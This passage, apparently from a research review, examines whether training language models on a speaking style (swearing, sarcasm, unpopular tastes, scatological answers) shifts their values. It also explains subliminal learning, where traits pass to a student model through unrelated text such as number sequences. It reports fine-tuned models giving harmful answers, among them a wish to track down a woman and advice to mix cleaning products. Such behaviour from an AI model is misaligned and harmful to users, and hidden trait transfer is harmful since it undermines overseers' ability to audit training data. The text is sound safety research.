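Both scores could fall whether the two vectors overlap strongly, oppose each other or don't overlap at all, so the failures don't show that the vectors overlap. If two vectors of equal length are perpendicular, they add up to a push 1.41 times as long as either. With a cosine of 0.68, the combined push is 1.83 times as long, which may be enough to damage the text. With a cosine of −0.55, the vectors partly cancel and the push is 0.95 times as long. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test random vectors of the same length, which would have shown how much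 of the interference comes from the size of the push.

The design also steers with both traits at once every time. To learn whether steering toward exaggeration also makes answers more malicious, a researcher would have to steer with the hyperbole vector alone and score the answers for evil. The 19 traits allow 342 such measurements, two for each pair, and a table of them would be far more informative for this question than the 171 two-trait combinations.

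### How values are arranged among themselves

If the model represents values as related, a manner that overlapped with one value would probably affect others too. In the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, basic human values form a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Benevolence, for example, is close to universalism, which is concern for all people, while self-direction conflicts with conformity.

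Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, asked whether value directions in language models follow this circle. They assembled about 26,000 questions, each with one answer that expresses one of 20 values and another that is neutral, and computed a direction for each value. With 20 values on the circle, each step is 18 degrees, so two values that are $k$ steps apart should have a similarity of

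$$T = \cos(18^\circ \times k)$$

The cosine should be 0.95 for neighbouring values, 0 for values a quarter of the circle apart, and −1 for opposites. Abootorabi and colleagues compared these predictions with the measured cosines for all 190 pairs.

In the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, directions computed as a simple difference of averages, essentially the persona-vector formula, had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the predictions. The best method, which uses SAE features, reached 0.51, so the circle is recognisable but far from exact. After instruction tuning, the correlations fell to 0.24 and 0.33. The paper's tiny p-values match a test that treats the 190 pairs as independent. Because each value occurs in 19 of those pairs, the p-values overstate how certain the result is.

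Three other methods optimise a vector until it changes the output in the desired way, or approximate such an optimisation. They steered about as well as the methods that average activations, but their correlations with the circle were no higher than 0.12 in the base model and close to zero after instruction tuning. So a vector can push a model toward a value without reflecting how that value relates to others. A manner vector and a value vector from an optimisation method might therefore have a cosine near zero even if the model's own representations of manner and values overlap, simply because the method found unrelated ways to change each output.

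Before computing the cosines, Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted the average of all 20 value directions from each one. This makes sense for comparing values with each other, but answers that express any value may be more earnest than neutral ones, and the subtraction would remove that shared tone. A study of manner and values should report the cosines both before and after this step, because the part that all values share is one of the more likely places to find a manner.

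The circle could also help distinguish a real change in values from a judge's reaction to tone. With the methods that followed the circle better, steering toward one value also raised compatible values and lowered opposing ones. If a verbal habit really made a model more benevolent, the model should also show more concern for all people and less interest in power. A judge responding only to the warmer wording would be less likely to give scores that fit this pattern.

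### Overlap that comes from the examples

A large cosine between the directions for a manner and a value could still come from the example answers rather than the model. Lu and colleagues' instructions for generating trait prompts include an example pair for the trait *impolite*. One prompt is an instruction to answer harshly, and the other is an instruction to remain "polite and respectful". Respect is a way of treating people, so an impoliteness vector from these prompts will include some disrespect as well as rude wording.

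A small amount of mixing produces a large cosine. Suppose that a model represents manner and value along two perpendicular axes. The examples of the manner differ by 1 unit in manner but also by 0.5 units in value, because rude answers tend to be a little unkind. The examples of the value differ by 1 unit in value and 0.5 in manner. The two vectors are then $(1, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 1)$, and

$$\cos = \frac{1 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1}{1.25} = 0.8$$

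The true cosine is 0. Careful prompt wording helps, but it can't guarantee that a model told to be sarcastic will stay exactly as kind.

A better safeguard is to cross the two properties. A researcher would collect answers of four kinds, with average activations $a_{MK}$ for mocking and kind, $a_{MC}$ for mocking and cruel, $a_{PK}$ for plain and kind, and $a_{PC}$ for plain and cruel. The two directions are then

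$$v_{\text{manner}} = \tfrac12\big[(a_{MK} - a_{PK}) + (a_{MC} - a_{PC})\big]$$

$$v_{\text{value}} = \tfrac12\big[(a_{PC} - a_{PK}) + (a_{MC} - a_{MK})\big]$$

The manner vector comes from subtractions between answers that are equally kind, and the value vector comes from subtractions between answers in the same manner. If judges confirm that the groups match, a large cosine between the two vectors can't come from a difference in kindness between the mocking and plain examples. A large cosine would then be good evidence that the model itself represents mockery and cruelty partly along the same direction.

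### The comparison that nobody has reported here

None of these studies reports a cosine between a purely verbal habit and a value, or steers a model with such a habit and then measures its advice. The Big Five vectors describe whole personalities, the Schwartz vectors don't cover manner, and Zeng and colleagues tested pairs to answer a different question. Lu and colleagues come closest, because their 240 traits include *metaphorical* and *concise* as well as *generous* and *callous*, but they compare each trait with the Assistant Axis or a principal component, not with each of the other traits.

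Given vectors for all 240 traits, the missing cosines can be computed with simple arithmetic, and Lu and colleagues have published their code. A useful first table would show the cosine between each verbal trait and each value, before and after removing the Assistant Axis. If *metaphorical* and *callous* overlapped only through the axis, their cosine would fall to about zero, which would suggest that the overlap came from both traits moving away from the assistant. If it stayed high, the link would be more specific. The goblin habit would need its own vector, computed by contrasting answers that mention goblins with answers that give the same advice but mention an equally fanciful creature or none.

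## Whether training a manner of speaking changes values

One way to test whether training a manner of speaking changes a model's values is to fine-tune one copy on harmless answers in an unusual manner and a control copy on the same answers in an ordinary manner, then compare the advice they give. This is more direct than measuring cosines between directions, which describe a model as it is and can't show what further training would do to it. Researchers have tried this test, or something close to it, with swearing, odd tastes, toilet humour and sarcasm. Most of the results were published on LessWrong, a discussion forum without peer review, and several are the work of one person.

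### A model that learned to swear

*Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* (Hunter, 2025) comes closest to this design. Hunter had Llama 3.1 8B write about randomly chosen Wikipedia article titles, then told another model to rewrite each answer with frequent swearing but keep the facts and advice the same. The rewrites didn't always follow these instructions, so two models checked each one and rejected it if it insulted the reader, added speculation or disparaged a group of people. About 2,000 rewrites passed both checks, and Hunter read 30 of them and found them satisfactory. Hunter fine-tuned one copy of Llama on the accepted rewrites and another on the original answers, then asked both copies the open questions from the insecure-code experiment.

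An automated judge rated many of the swearing model's answers as misaligned. Hunter read the 75 lowest-rated answers and considered only 10 clearly malicious and two others selfish but not malicious. Family members checked ten of Hunter's classifications. The comparison model, apparently the copy trained on clean answers, gave no malicious answers.

Many of the other answers were crude, eccentric or opinionated. The swearing model's answer when offered one wish was a complete FBI file on the rock band The Doors. Its plans for ruling the world often included left-wing policies such as a global minimum wage. One of the nastier answers was a request for help finding a woman who had left, whatever it took. Hunter concluded that all the answers were consistent with a person who swears a lot, and that even the harmful ones resembled ordinary human nastiness more than the cartoonish evil of other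 misaligned models.

This is roughly what the intermediate view predicts, that training a model to swear unprompted shifts it toward a crude character who mostly means well. The result is harder to reconcile with the surface view, because the training data contained no selfish wishes or politics. But the evidence is thin. Hunter trained only one model, and the post reports 10 malicious answers without giving the total number of answers, so we can't calculate a rate. The swearing also made it obvious which model had written an answer, so the review could not be blind.

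Hunter also suggests a simpler mechanism. Training may only have made swear words more likely, and once an answer contains one, the model continues it as a person who swears would. A researcher could test this by giving the original Llama the beginning of each answer, up to and including the first swear word, and letting it write the rest. If the original model finished the answers in the same way, the connection between swearing and selfishness must have existed before the training, which would only have made the model swear more often.

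### How a judge can mistake swearing for misalignment

Hunter noticed early, in a trial run of 200 answers, that the judge penalized crude language. It gave 10 out of 100 for alignment to an enthusiastic, very crude description of the Svalbard seed vault, written in reply to a bored user. Hunter switched to a different judge model and told it that profanity and informal language are not misalignment if the message is helpful and harmless. A check on a sample of the training data showed that the new judge was still biased, but less so. The bias was weakest for answers that differed from ordinary ones only in their swear words, and stronger for answers with a generally gruff or sassy tone. One answer that scored 0 insulted a bored user but also asked what was boring them and offered to help.

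A biased judge can create the appearance of a link between manner and values. Let $h$ be the true share of harmful answers, $s$ the share of those that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The misalignment rate that the researcher sees is

$$p = h s + (1 - h) f$$

Suppose that 1% of a model's answers are harmful both before and after it learns to swear, and that the judge catches 90% of them. Before the training, the judge never flags a harmless answer, so it flags 0.9% of all answers. Afterward, it also flags 10% of the harmless answers because of the swearing, which raises the total to 10.8%. The researcher would report a twelvefold increase in misalignment even though the model's values hadn't changed. Across models that had learned to swear to different degrees, measured misalignment would also rise with the amount of swearing, which could be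 mistaken for evidence that the two share an internal representation.

The bias can also distort persona vectors. If a judge biased against swearing selects the answers used to compute a malice vector, it will put too many profane answers in the malicious group, which inflates the cosine similarity between the malice and swearing vectors.

If the researcher knows the judge's error rates, rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

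$$h = \frac{p - f}{s - f}$$

With $p = 12\%$, $f = 10\%$ and $s = 90\%$, the true rate is 2.5%. But the estimate is sensitive to $f$. If $f$ is really 9%, the true rate is 3.7%, and if it is 11%, the true rate is 1.3%.

Measuring $f$ requires answers that are known to be harmless but have the manner in question. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), a study of language models as judges, contains a prompt that could help produce them by telling a model to make an answer as "cynical, sarcastic, rude and jeering as possible" without changing its core meaning or correcting its mistakes. A researcher could have the judge score the original and the rewrite, and attribute any difference to the manner. However, the prompt also encourages the model to annoy the reader, which changes how the answer treats a person as well as how it sounds. Hunter's filtered rewrites are a better starting point for testing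 swearing alone, though a judge may score swearing differently in an encyclopedia entry than in marriage advice.

Style-blind scoring avoids the correction. Another model would rewrite every answer from both copies in the same plain prose, keeping the recommendations and the apparent intent, and the judge would see only the rewrites. People would have to compare a sample with the originals, since the rewriting could remove harm along with the swearing. Insults are a particular problem because they are partly a choice of words and partly a way of treating someone. The safest approach would be to count insults separately and test the advice with multiple-choice questions.

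### The directions for swearing and malice

In a later draft, *Geometric Structure of Emergent Misalignment*, Hunter compared internal directions from six fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Hunter had trained two of them, the swearing model and one trained on malicious code. Other researchers had trained the rest on risky financial advice, dangerous sports advice and, in two separate projects, bad medical advice. Hunter computed the directions by subtracting each model's average activation on neutral prompts from its average on harmful prompts.

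| Pair of models | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Medical advice, two separate projects | 0.85 |
| Financial and sports advice | 0.75 |
| Swearing and malicious code | 0.41 |
| Malicious code and medical advice | −0.08 |
| Swearing and medical advice | −0.24 |

Hunter first claimed that there are at least two independent misalignment directions, and later concluded that there are several. Drake and Eberstadt's results for Qwen make this conclusion plausible, since different kinds of harmful data produced largely separate directions.

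The cosine of 0.41 between swearing and malicious code would be the most relevant result on shared structure if it were reliable. But Hunter trained both models, and the training procedure itself seems to have an effect. Hunter's models had an average similarity of 0.15 to the original Llama, compared with 0.61 for the main group of models from other researchers. A direction from the copy trained on clean answers would show how much of the 0.41 comes from the procedure. The subtraction may also capture how a model recognises a harmful request rather than how it misbehaves. Apart from the medical pair, each kind of training had only one run. The draft's introduction also describes a dominant shared component, which contradicts its results.

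Steering with Hunter's two directions made the other researchers' models more misaligned, reaching 57–64% of the effect that Hunter's measure counts as full transfer. The reverse transfer reached only 12–15%. But the scores came from an adapted version of the same evaluation, so a direction that made a model swear would raise its misalignment score even if its advice stayed the same.

Hunter also trained a model on answers in African American Vernacular English and counts it among the aligned models in the draft, but gives no separate misalignment rate for it. This is weak evidence that a departure from the assistant's usual English isn't enough to make a model misaligned. The intermediate view predicts this result, because speaking a dialect isn't evidence of whether the speaker means harm.

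### Unpopular taste

Misaligned models seem to have unusual aesthetic preferences. Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, took models that had become misaligned after training on medical disinformation, lies or examples of cheating to earn a reward, and asked them about art, music and atmosphere. They tended to choose things that most people dislike, and they were much more likely than the original model to state a preference at all.

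Woodruff then reversed the experiment. Claude Sonnet 4 expanded an initial selection of unpopular preferences, and each training example paired an open question about taste with an unpopular answer. None of the prompts used to generate the data mentioned harm. After training on this data, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to the questions from the insecure-code experiment 15.9% of the time on average. That is close to the 20% that Betley and colleagues measured after training GPT-4o on insecure code, although the models are different.

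To check whether stating any preference would have this effect, Woodruff trained a control model on popular tastes expressed in the same contexts and with the same force. It was notably less misaligned. Woodruff also made four data sets with longer answers that explained the preference, varying how popular it was and how strongly the model expressed it. Unpopular tastes caused misalignment even when expressed mildly and explained at length. The results also held for Qwen2.5-32B. Tan and colleagues, including Woodruff, later saw the same effect in GPT-4.1 when they tested inoculation prompts.

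These are the best controls in any of the forum experiments. The result is a serious problem for a broad version of the surface view, since liking ugly buildings harms nobody. It is less of a problem for a version that covers only verbal habits, because training a model to prefer what most people reject is closer to changing a value than training it to overuse a word.

Both views that involve a persona can explain the result, but the intermediate view's explanation depends on what the unpopular taste implies about the speaker. A commenter on Woodruff's note points out that someone who names a widely mocked band with a smirk wants a reaction, while someone who names it with embarrassment probably just likes the band. The commenter suggests training a model to express unpopular tastes sheepishly. If misalignment comes from an urge to provoke, this model should be less misaligned than Woodruff's.

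Another commenter asks whether the model has become evil or merely contrary. Many harmful opinions are also unpopular, so a model that had learned to disagree with most people would often look misaligned. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs opinions that are unpopular but sound, such as the commenter's example of Claude's view that "follow your passion" is poor career advice. A contrary model should keep that view, while a malicious one might switch to the popular advice because it is worse.

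### Correct answers about excrement

The day after Woodruff's note, Bostock (2025) tried an even sillier habit in *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 correct but scatological answers to everyday questions. For example, it answered "Dog poo" when asked what one might find on a pavement, and suggested manure when asked how a farmer might improve crop yields. A separate copy of Claude found nothing harmful in the answers. Bostock fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, on these answers and sampled 200 responses to each of eight open questions.

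Most answers were fine, but a few were harmful in ways unrelated to excrement. They included a wish to break into government computers and advice to combine household cleaning products. Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind the insecure-code experiment, commented that fine-tuning even on benign data can cause 1–2% misalignment on such questions, and asked for a control. Bostock trained another copy on ordinary answers to the same questions, and it gave fewer harmful answers.

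That control is inconclusive because the scatological answers also changed the model more than the ordinary ones did. Training loss measures how surprising the data is to the model, and a loss of $L$ nats per token corresponds to a typical token probability of $e^{-L}$. The loss fell from about 6 nats (a probability of 0.25%) to near 1 nat (37%) for the scatological answers, and from about 3 nats (5%) to near 1 nat for the ordinary ones. A larger change might disturb safety training more, whatever the answers are about.

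A variation on the experiment does not fit that explanation well. *Will Non-Dual Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* (2025) kept the references to excrement but rewrote the answers in the language of non-dual meditation, which denies any separation between the self and the world. According to a comment on Bostock's post, the loss for this data began even higher, at about 7 nats, yet the model gave fewer harmful answers than Bostock's. In the role of ruler of the world, for example, it said that all power is illusion. The kind of speech therefore seems to matter as well as the size of the change, which fits the idea that a model infers a speaker from the text.

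A commenter on the non-dual experiment objected that the model had probably learned only to sound like a mystic and had hardly learned the scatological theme. A model that answers every question with a remark about awareness also has few chances to recommend anything dangerous, so its low harm score isn't evidence of better values. Bostock's project took an afternoon, and both experiments used GPT-4.1 Mini as the only judge. The experiments mainly show that a model trained on harmless-looking data can give a few harmful answers afterward, and that controls should match the size of the change.

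### Sarcasm in Llama and Qwen

Sarcasm may carry values with it, since Wang and colleagues found several sarcasm latents among those that make GPT-4o misaligned. *Context Awareness* (2026), another forum report, tested whether training a model to have a particular character makes it easier or harder to corrupt later. It used versions of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B that other researchers had trained toward 11 characters, including sarcastic, humorous, poetic, loving and good ones. That training starts from a constitution, a written list of traits. The model learns from preferred and rejected answers based on the list, then from its own reflections on its character.

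The experiment fine-tuned each version on harmful financial, medical or sports advice and collected 1,200 answers to general questions. GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers for alignment out of 100, and those scoring 30 or lower counted as critically misaligned. The sarcastic Llama gave such answers 17.2% of the time, while the good and loving Llamas never did. In Qwen, however, the rate was 5.3% for the sarcastic version and 7.0% for the version without character training.

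The Qwen result is weak evidence for the mild protection described in the report. The two rates correspond to about 64 and 84 answers out of 1,200, a difference of only about 1.7 standard errors even if all the answers were independent. Every character lowered Qwen's rate, even one whose constitution described misaligned behaviour, so the extra training itself may have helped. Under *Context Awareness*, the researchers say they were exploring controls for this, including a neutral constitution and ordinary LoRA fine-tuning.

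The report suggests that sarcasm made Llama so much more vulnerable because sarcasm training taught the model to say the opposite of what it means, which made misaligned text easier to produce. A sarcastic character could also give terrible financial advice without acting out of character, so the harmful training would meet less resistance. As with GPT-4o's sarcasm latents, though, some of the 17.2% may be mockery that the judge took literally, and the report doesn't give a count from human readers.

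Qwen may not be as unaffected as these figures suggest. *Side Effects of Character Training* (2026), an anonymous preprint, tested the same family of character-trained Qwen models without any harmful fine-tuning. The models answered moral dilemmas, and other models compared pairs of answers for how well they matched a given constitution. The results are in Elo points, where 400 points correspond to a factor of ten in the underlying score. On the misalignment constitution, the sarcastic Qwen scored 140 points above the original, while the Qwen trained on that constitution scored only 115 above it. The underlying scores were therefore

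$$10^{140/400} \approx 2.2 \quad \text{and} \quad 10^{115/400} \approx 1.9$$

times the original model's. The link also ran the other way, since the misalignment-trained Qwen scored 52 points above the original for sarcasm.

This result may be compatible with *Context Awareness*, though it seems to contradict it, because the experiments measure different things. A sarcastic model could give worse answers to moral dilemmas and still be no easier to corrupt with bad medical advice. The preprint's scoring is weakened by using the trained models as judges, since misaligned models may judge badly, as the preprint acknowledges. Training Qwen on any character except goodness, even the loving one, also lowered its score on the goodness constitution, so a small loss of goodness can't be attributed to any particular manner.

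### Asking for a style instead of training it

Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, studied how requesting one style in a prompt affects other qualities of the response. They surveyed 127 papers about conversational agents and found 12 styles that developers commonly request, including concise, polite, friendly and expert. They then collected 12,200 responses from GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3 8B to opening messages from real and everyday conversations, with and without a requested style. Qwen3-8B compared each styled response with a neutral one and judged which showed more of each of the 12 qualities.

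A win rate of 50% means the request made no difference. Responses to a request for conciseness won 25.6% of the comparisons for expertise and 23.2% for helpfulness. Cho and colleagues describe the styles as deeply entangled and report that attempts to restore a lost quality often weaken the requested style. Their results for five pairs, each in a single model, show when this happens. Each arrow in the table goes from the win rate when the prompt requests only the first quality to the win rate when it requests both.

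| Requested quality | Quality that suffered | Win rate for the requested quality | Win rate for the other quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Expert | 81.2% → 48.2% | 28.1% → 70.9% |
| Efficient | Helpful | 53.2% → 39.4% | 29.1% → 94.5% |
| Curious | Empathetic | 82.2% → 93.4% | 43.8% → 87.8% |
| Engaging | Impartial | 98.2% → 99.0% | 30.4% → 48.4% |
| Polite | Efficient | 69.7% → 98.3% | 44.0% → 64.1% |

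Only the requests for concise and efficient answers produced a conflict, and these are the styles that shorten answers. A short answer has less room to show knowledge, so length may explain the conflict without any overlap inside the model. In the other three pairs, Llama or Qwen could improve both qualities at once. These results also reflect how an answer seems to a judge, and an answer that seems less expert may contain equally good advice.

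Unlike training, a prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, and its effect lasts only while it remains in the conversation. A prompt can also supply a reason for the style, such as a user's request for swearing, whereas training on unrequested sarcasm affects conversations where nobody wants it. Prompting a model to use a style therefore doesn't show whether training it on that style would have side effects.

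*Side Effects of Character Training* compared training with prompting by giving the original Qwen each constitution as a system prompt. With prompting, the link between sarcasm and misalignment disappeared. The judges described the prompted sarcasm as an obvious performance, full of irony and mock enthusiasm, but the trained model's answers as more subtly harmful. By contrast, Hunter claims that models prompted to swear show misalignment without any fine-tuning, but gives no figures, and the judge's bias against profanity could produce the same impression.

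The preprint also reports an experiment that combined each of three trained characters (loving, sarcastic and misaligned) with prompts for the same three. The trained character accounted for 78.5% of the variation in scores and the prompt for 21.5%. A loving prompt could undo most of the misaligned model's bad behaviour, while the loving model hardly changed under any prompt. ChatGPT mentioned goblins when users hadn't asked for them, so experiments on training are a better guide to that habit than experiments on prompts.

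## Whether unrelated text can carry a trait from model to model

In the fine-tuning experiments so far, a person reading the training data could usually see what was odd about it, such as the swearing or the hidden security holes. Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from a teacher model to a student trained on the teacher's seemingly unrelated output. Even when that output consists entirely of three-digit numbers, the student can come to prefer the teacher's favourite animal. According to both views that involve a persona, traits are linked because they go together in human writing. People don't associate 845 with cats, so subliminal learning must depend on another kind of link, which could also tie a verbal habit to a value.

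### A preference for cats, passed on in numbers

Cloud and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B. The teacher was an ordinary copy of the model with a system prompt saying that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. The researchers asked it to continue sequences such as "378, 232, 489, 550" and kept only the answers made up entirely of three-digit numbers and separators. They fine-tuned a second copy of the model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining examples, without the cat prompt. Then they asked the student for its favourite animal in 50 wordings, 100 times each, and counted the answers that contained "cat".

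Blank, Bhatia and colleagues added a stricter filter in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026). Another language model searched the sequences for any connection to cats, such as 9 for a cat's nine lives, or 99 97 116, which spells "cat" in ASCII. The student still named cats 67.7% of the time on average over six runs, compared with 2.0% for the original model. The runs varied a good deal, and the 95% confidence interval for the average was 49% to 86%.

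Ordinary prose can also carry a preference. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) trained student models on a biased model's faithful paraphrases of existing text. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to the preference and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted it. For eagles, the increases were 11.1 and 12.8 points. Since the preferences rose even when the text contradicted them, the students can't have learned them from what the text says.

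### Why a shared starting model matters

A short calculation explains why a student might move toward its teacher whatever the training text is about. Suppose the student and teacher start from the same weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher acquires its trait through a small change. The teacher's weights are then $\theta_0 + \varepsilon d$, where $d$ is the direction of the change and $\varepsilon$ is a small number. Let $J$ be the Jacobian, a table of how much each output on the training prompts changes when each weight changes. To first order, the teacher's outputs differ from those of the untrained student by $\varepsilon J d$.

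The student trains to reduce the squared error $\tfrac12 |f(\theta) - f_T|^2$ between its outputs $f(\theta)$ and the teacher's outputs $f_T$. At the start, the gradient of this error is $-\varepsilon J^\top J d$, and one training step of size $h$ goes in the opposite direction:

$$\Delta\theta = h\,\varepsilon\, J^\top J d$$

Multiplying this step by $d$ shows how far it takes the student in the teacher's direction:

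$$d^\top \Delta\theta = h\,\varepsilon\, d^\top J^\top J d = h\,\varepsilon\,|Jd|^2 \ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the step never takes the student away from the teacher. It brings the student closer unless $Jd = 0$, meaning the teacher's new trait has no first-order effect on its outputs for these prompts. Training on requests for numbers therefore moves the student toward the teacher if a preference for cats changes the teacher's choice of digits even slightly.

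If the student starts from another model, most of the difference between the two sets of outputs comes from differences between the models other than the trait. The student also has its own Jacobian, so the product is no longer a square and can be negative. Experimental results are consistent with this. When Blank and colleagues trained Qwen on numbers from OLMo, another open model, that had a preference for cats, Qwen named cats 1.2% of the time, slightly less often than before. Even Qwen models of other sizes did not pick up the trait from the 7B teacher's numbers, and their rates changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 points. There may be exceptions. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work in which a trait passed between different models when the queries covered a broad range of meanings.

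The calculation covers only the first step, but researchers have followed many steps in a much smaller network that recognises handwritten digits. The teacher learns to classify the digits and has extra outputs that are not used in this training. A student with the same starting weights then trains only to match those extra outputs. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), these students classified digits correctly 55% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing. The training steps pointed slightly toward better digit recognition 78% of the time, with an average cosine of only 0.0075.

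Even a cosine of 0.0075 can add up over many steps. If the direction of better digit recognition stayed fixed, 1,000 equal steps would move the student 7.5 step lengths along it. In a network with about 270,000 weights, 1,000 steps in random directions would typically move the student only 0.06 step lengths along that direction. Madl (2026) uses a network of that size for the same kind of test in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*. Before any student training, Madl measured the cosine between the student's first update and the teacher's change. Across many of these networks, this cosine predicted how much would transfer, with a rank correlation of about 0.95.

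### What else the same step can change

The guarantee applies only to the product with $d$. Suppose $g$ is the gradient of some other behaviour, meaning the direction in which the weights would have to move to increase it fastest. One training step changes this behaviour by

$$g^\top \Delta\theta = h\,\varepsilon\, g^\top J^\top J d$$

This can be positive or negative because it isn't a square. For example, suppose a model has two weights and one output, the teacher's change is $d = (1, 0)$, and the Jacobian is $J = (1, 2)$. Then $Jd = 1$, and the student's step is $h\varepsilon$ times $(1, 2)$.

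| Gradient of the behaviour | Effect of the teacher's change | Effect of the student's step |
|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | $+\varepsilon$ | $+h\varepsilon$ |
| $(1, -1)$ | $+\varepsilon$ | $-h\varepsilon$ |
| $(0, 1)$ | $0$ | $+2h\varepsilon$ |

The student moves toward the teacher overall, but one behaviour that increased in the teacher decreases in the student, and another changes only in the student. Even the preference for cats has its own gradient, so the calculation does not strictly guarantee that the student will name cats more often. It would guarantee this if the teacher had acquired its preference in a single gradient step, because $d$ and $g$ would then point in the same direction.

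By the same reasoning, training on a goblin-loving model's text could change a student's honesty in either direction or not at all, depending on which weights the two behaviours share. Researchers have measured such spillover only between closely related traits. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) gave Qwen teachers preferences for 30 colours and found that each student also became more likely to name certain related colours, in clear clusters. Similar colours became more likely together early in training, and the effects separated later. Nief and colleagues noticed that students of wolf-loving teachers often named wolverines, and students of dragonfly-loving teachers often liked bees.

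### Entangled tokens, divergence tokens and steering vectors

The calculation doesn't say how a preference for digits turns into a preference for animals. Zur and colleagues proposed an answer based on the model's output layer, which has a vector $u_k$ for each token and scores the token by its product with the final activation $h$. A model has many more tokens than there are numbers in $h$, so the vectors can't all be perpendicular. Anything that moves $h$ along the vector for "owl" also raises the score of "087" if

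$$u_{\text{owl}} \cdot u_{087} > 0$$

Two tokens are entangled when making one more likely also makes the other more likely. If "owl" and "087" are entangled, a teacher model that favors owls would write "087" slightly more often, and a student model trained to write "087" would become more likely to write "owl".

Schrodi and colleagues later removed the entangled tokens from the training data, and the preference still transferred. They traced the signal to divergence tokens, the few positions where teachers with different favourite animals would write different next tokens. Nief and colleagues report that hiding these positions from the student eliminated the effect. This shows which digits matter, but not how a digit changes an answer about animals. Blank and colleagues add that entanglement can't explain why a student that likes cats never names them as its least favourite animal, since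 simply making the word "cat" more likely would affect that answer too.

Output vectors do matter in a related experiment by Madl, who removed a name, such as a brand, from what the student learned but left in other tokens with similar vectors. The student's probability for the name still rose about 2,500-fold, to 0.40 on average. Making the name's vector perpendicular to the vectors of those tokens nearly eliminated the increase, while a random edit of the same size did not. But many of those tokens have similar meanings, so the result is less puzzling than a preference that passes through digits.

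Blank and colleagues propose that the student learns a steering vector. This would extend the calculation above, which assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, to a teacher with only a system prompt. Such a teacher has the same weights as the student, so $d$ is zero. But if the prompt acts like a vector $v$ added to the teacher's activations, the same argument works. Let $K$ be the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to an added vector. If the student learns such a vector starting from zero, its first step is $h K^\top K v$. The dot product of this step with $v$ is $h|Kv|^2$, which again is never negative.

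To test this, they computed one vector for the teacher's prompt and one for the student's fine-tuning:

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \overline{h}_{\text{cat prompt}} - \overline{h}_{\text{neutral prompt}} \qquad v_{\text{student}} = \overline{h}_{\text{fine-tuned}} - \overline{h}_{\text{original}}$$

Each $\overline h$ is an average activation over requests for numbers. The cosine similarity between the teacher's vector and the change in the student rose steadily during training, but it stayed near 0.1 in a student trained on numbers from a neutral teacher.

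When the researchers removed $v_{\text{teacher}}$ from the cat-loving teacher as it wrote, its numbers passed on almost none of the preference. When they used $v_{\text{teacher}}$ to steer a model with no cat prompt, that model's numbers did pass on the preference. In the trained student, undoing the change along $v_{\text{student}}$ removed more than half of the preference, but not all of it.

A model trained on the numbers learns the vector because the vector makes the numbers easier to predict. Adding $v_{\text{teacher}}$ to the original model reduced its average loss on the cat-loving teacher's sequences from 0.727 to 0.682 per token, about a third of the reduction that the cat prompt produced.

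This account also explains why only some preferences transfer. Blank and colleagues steered Qwen with vectors for 16 animals. The more a vector changed Qwen's stated preference, the better that preference generally transferred through numbers, with a correlation of 0.75. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect, and none of these preferences transferred. Students also learned random vectors from their teachers' numbers, but acquired no recognisable trait. On this account, Qwen can likewise learn the raccoon vector without coming to prefer raccoons. Peacocks were a partial exception, since their vector steered Qwen well but the preference transferred only after 10 passes through the data instead of the usual two.

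A single vector doesn't seem to be enough for more complicated traits. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a newer Qwen model to count letters in lists of words, then had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions. A student trained on these answers improved from 27.3% to 44.1% at counting letters, while one trained on the original model's answers stayed at 26.6%. The student reached 59.8% when the researchers applied LoRA only to the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. The best steering vector they found reached 48.8%, even though they had optimised it directly on counting problems. The vector failed completely on counts above the training range, where the attention-only student was right 11.1% of the time.

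Accurate letter counting isn't tied to a recognisable character with typical opinions and manners. If this skill can pass between models through unrelated answers, then transfer doesn't require a persona.

### How LoRA rank and the system prompt affect transfer

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA. They varied its rank, which limits how complex the change to the weights can be, and also changed the system prompts used in training and testing. Qwen's default prompt identifies the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. The ChatGPT version replaces these names with ChatGPT and OpenAI. The table gives the percentage of answers naming wolves, which was 8.9% before training.

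| Prompt in training | Prompt in testing | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 37.1 | 22.0 |
| Qwen | Empty | 11.4 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 10.8 | 10.7 |
| Qwen | ChatGPT | 16.8 | 18.8 | 19.9 | 16.8 | 15.5 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 61.0 | 97.9 | 95.7 | 36.0 | 17.9 |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

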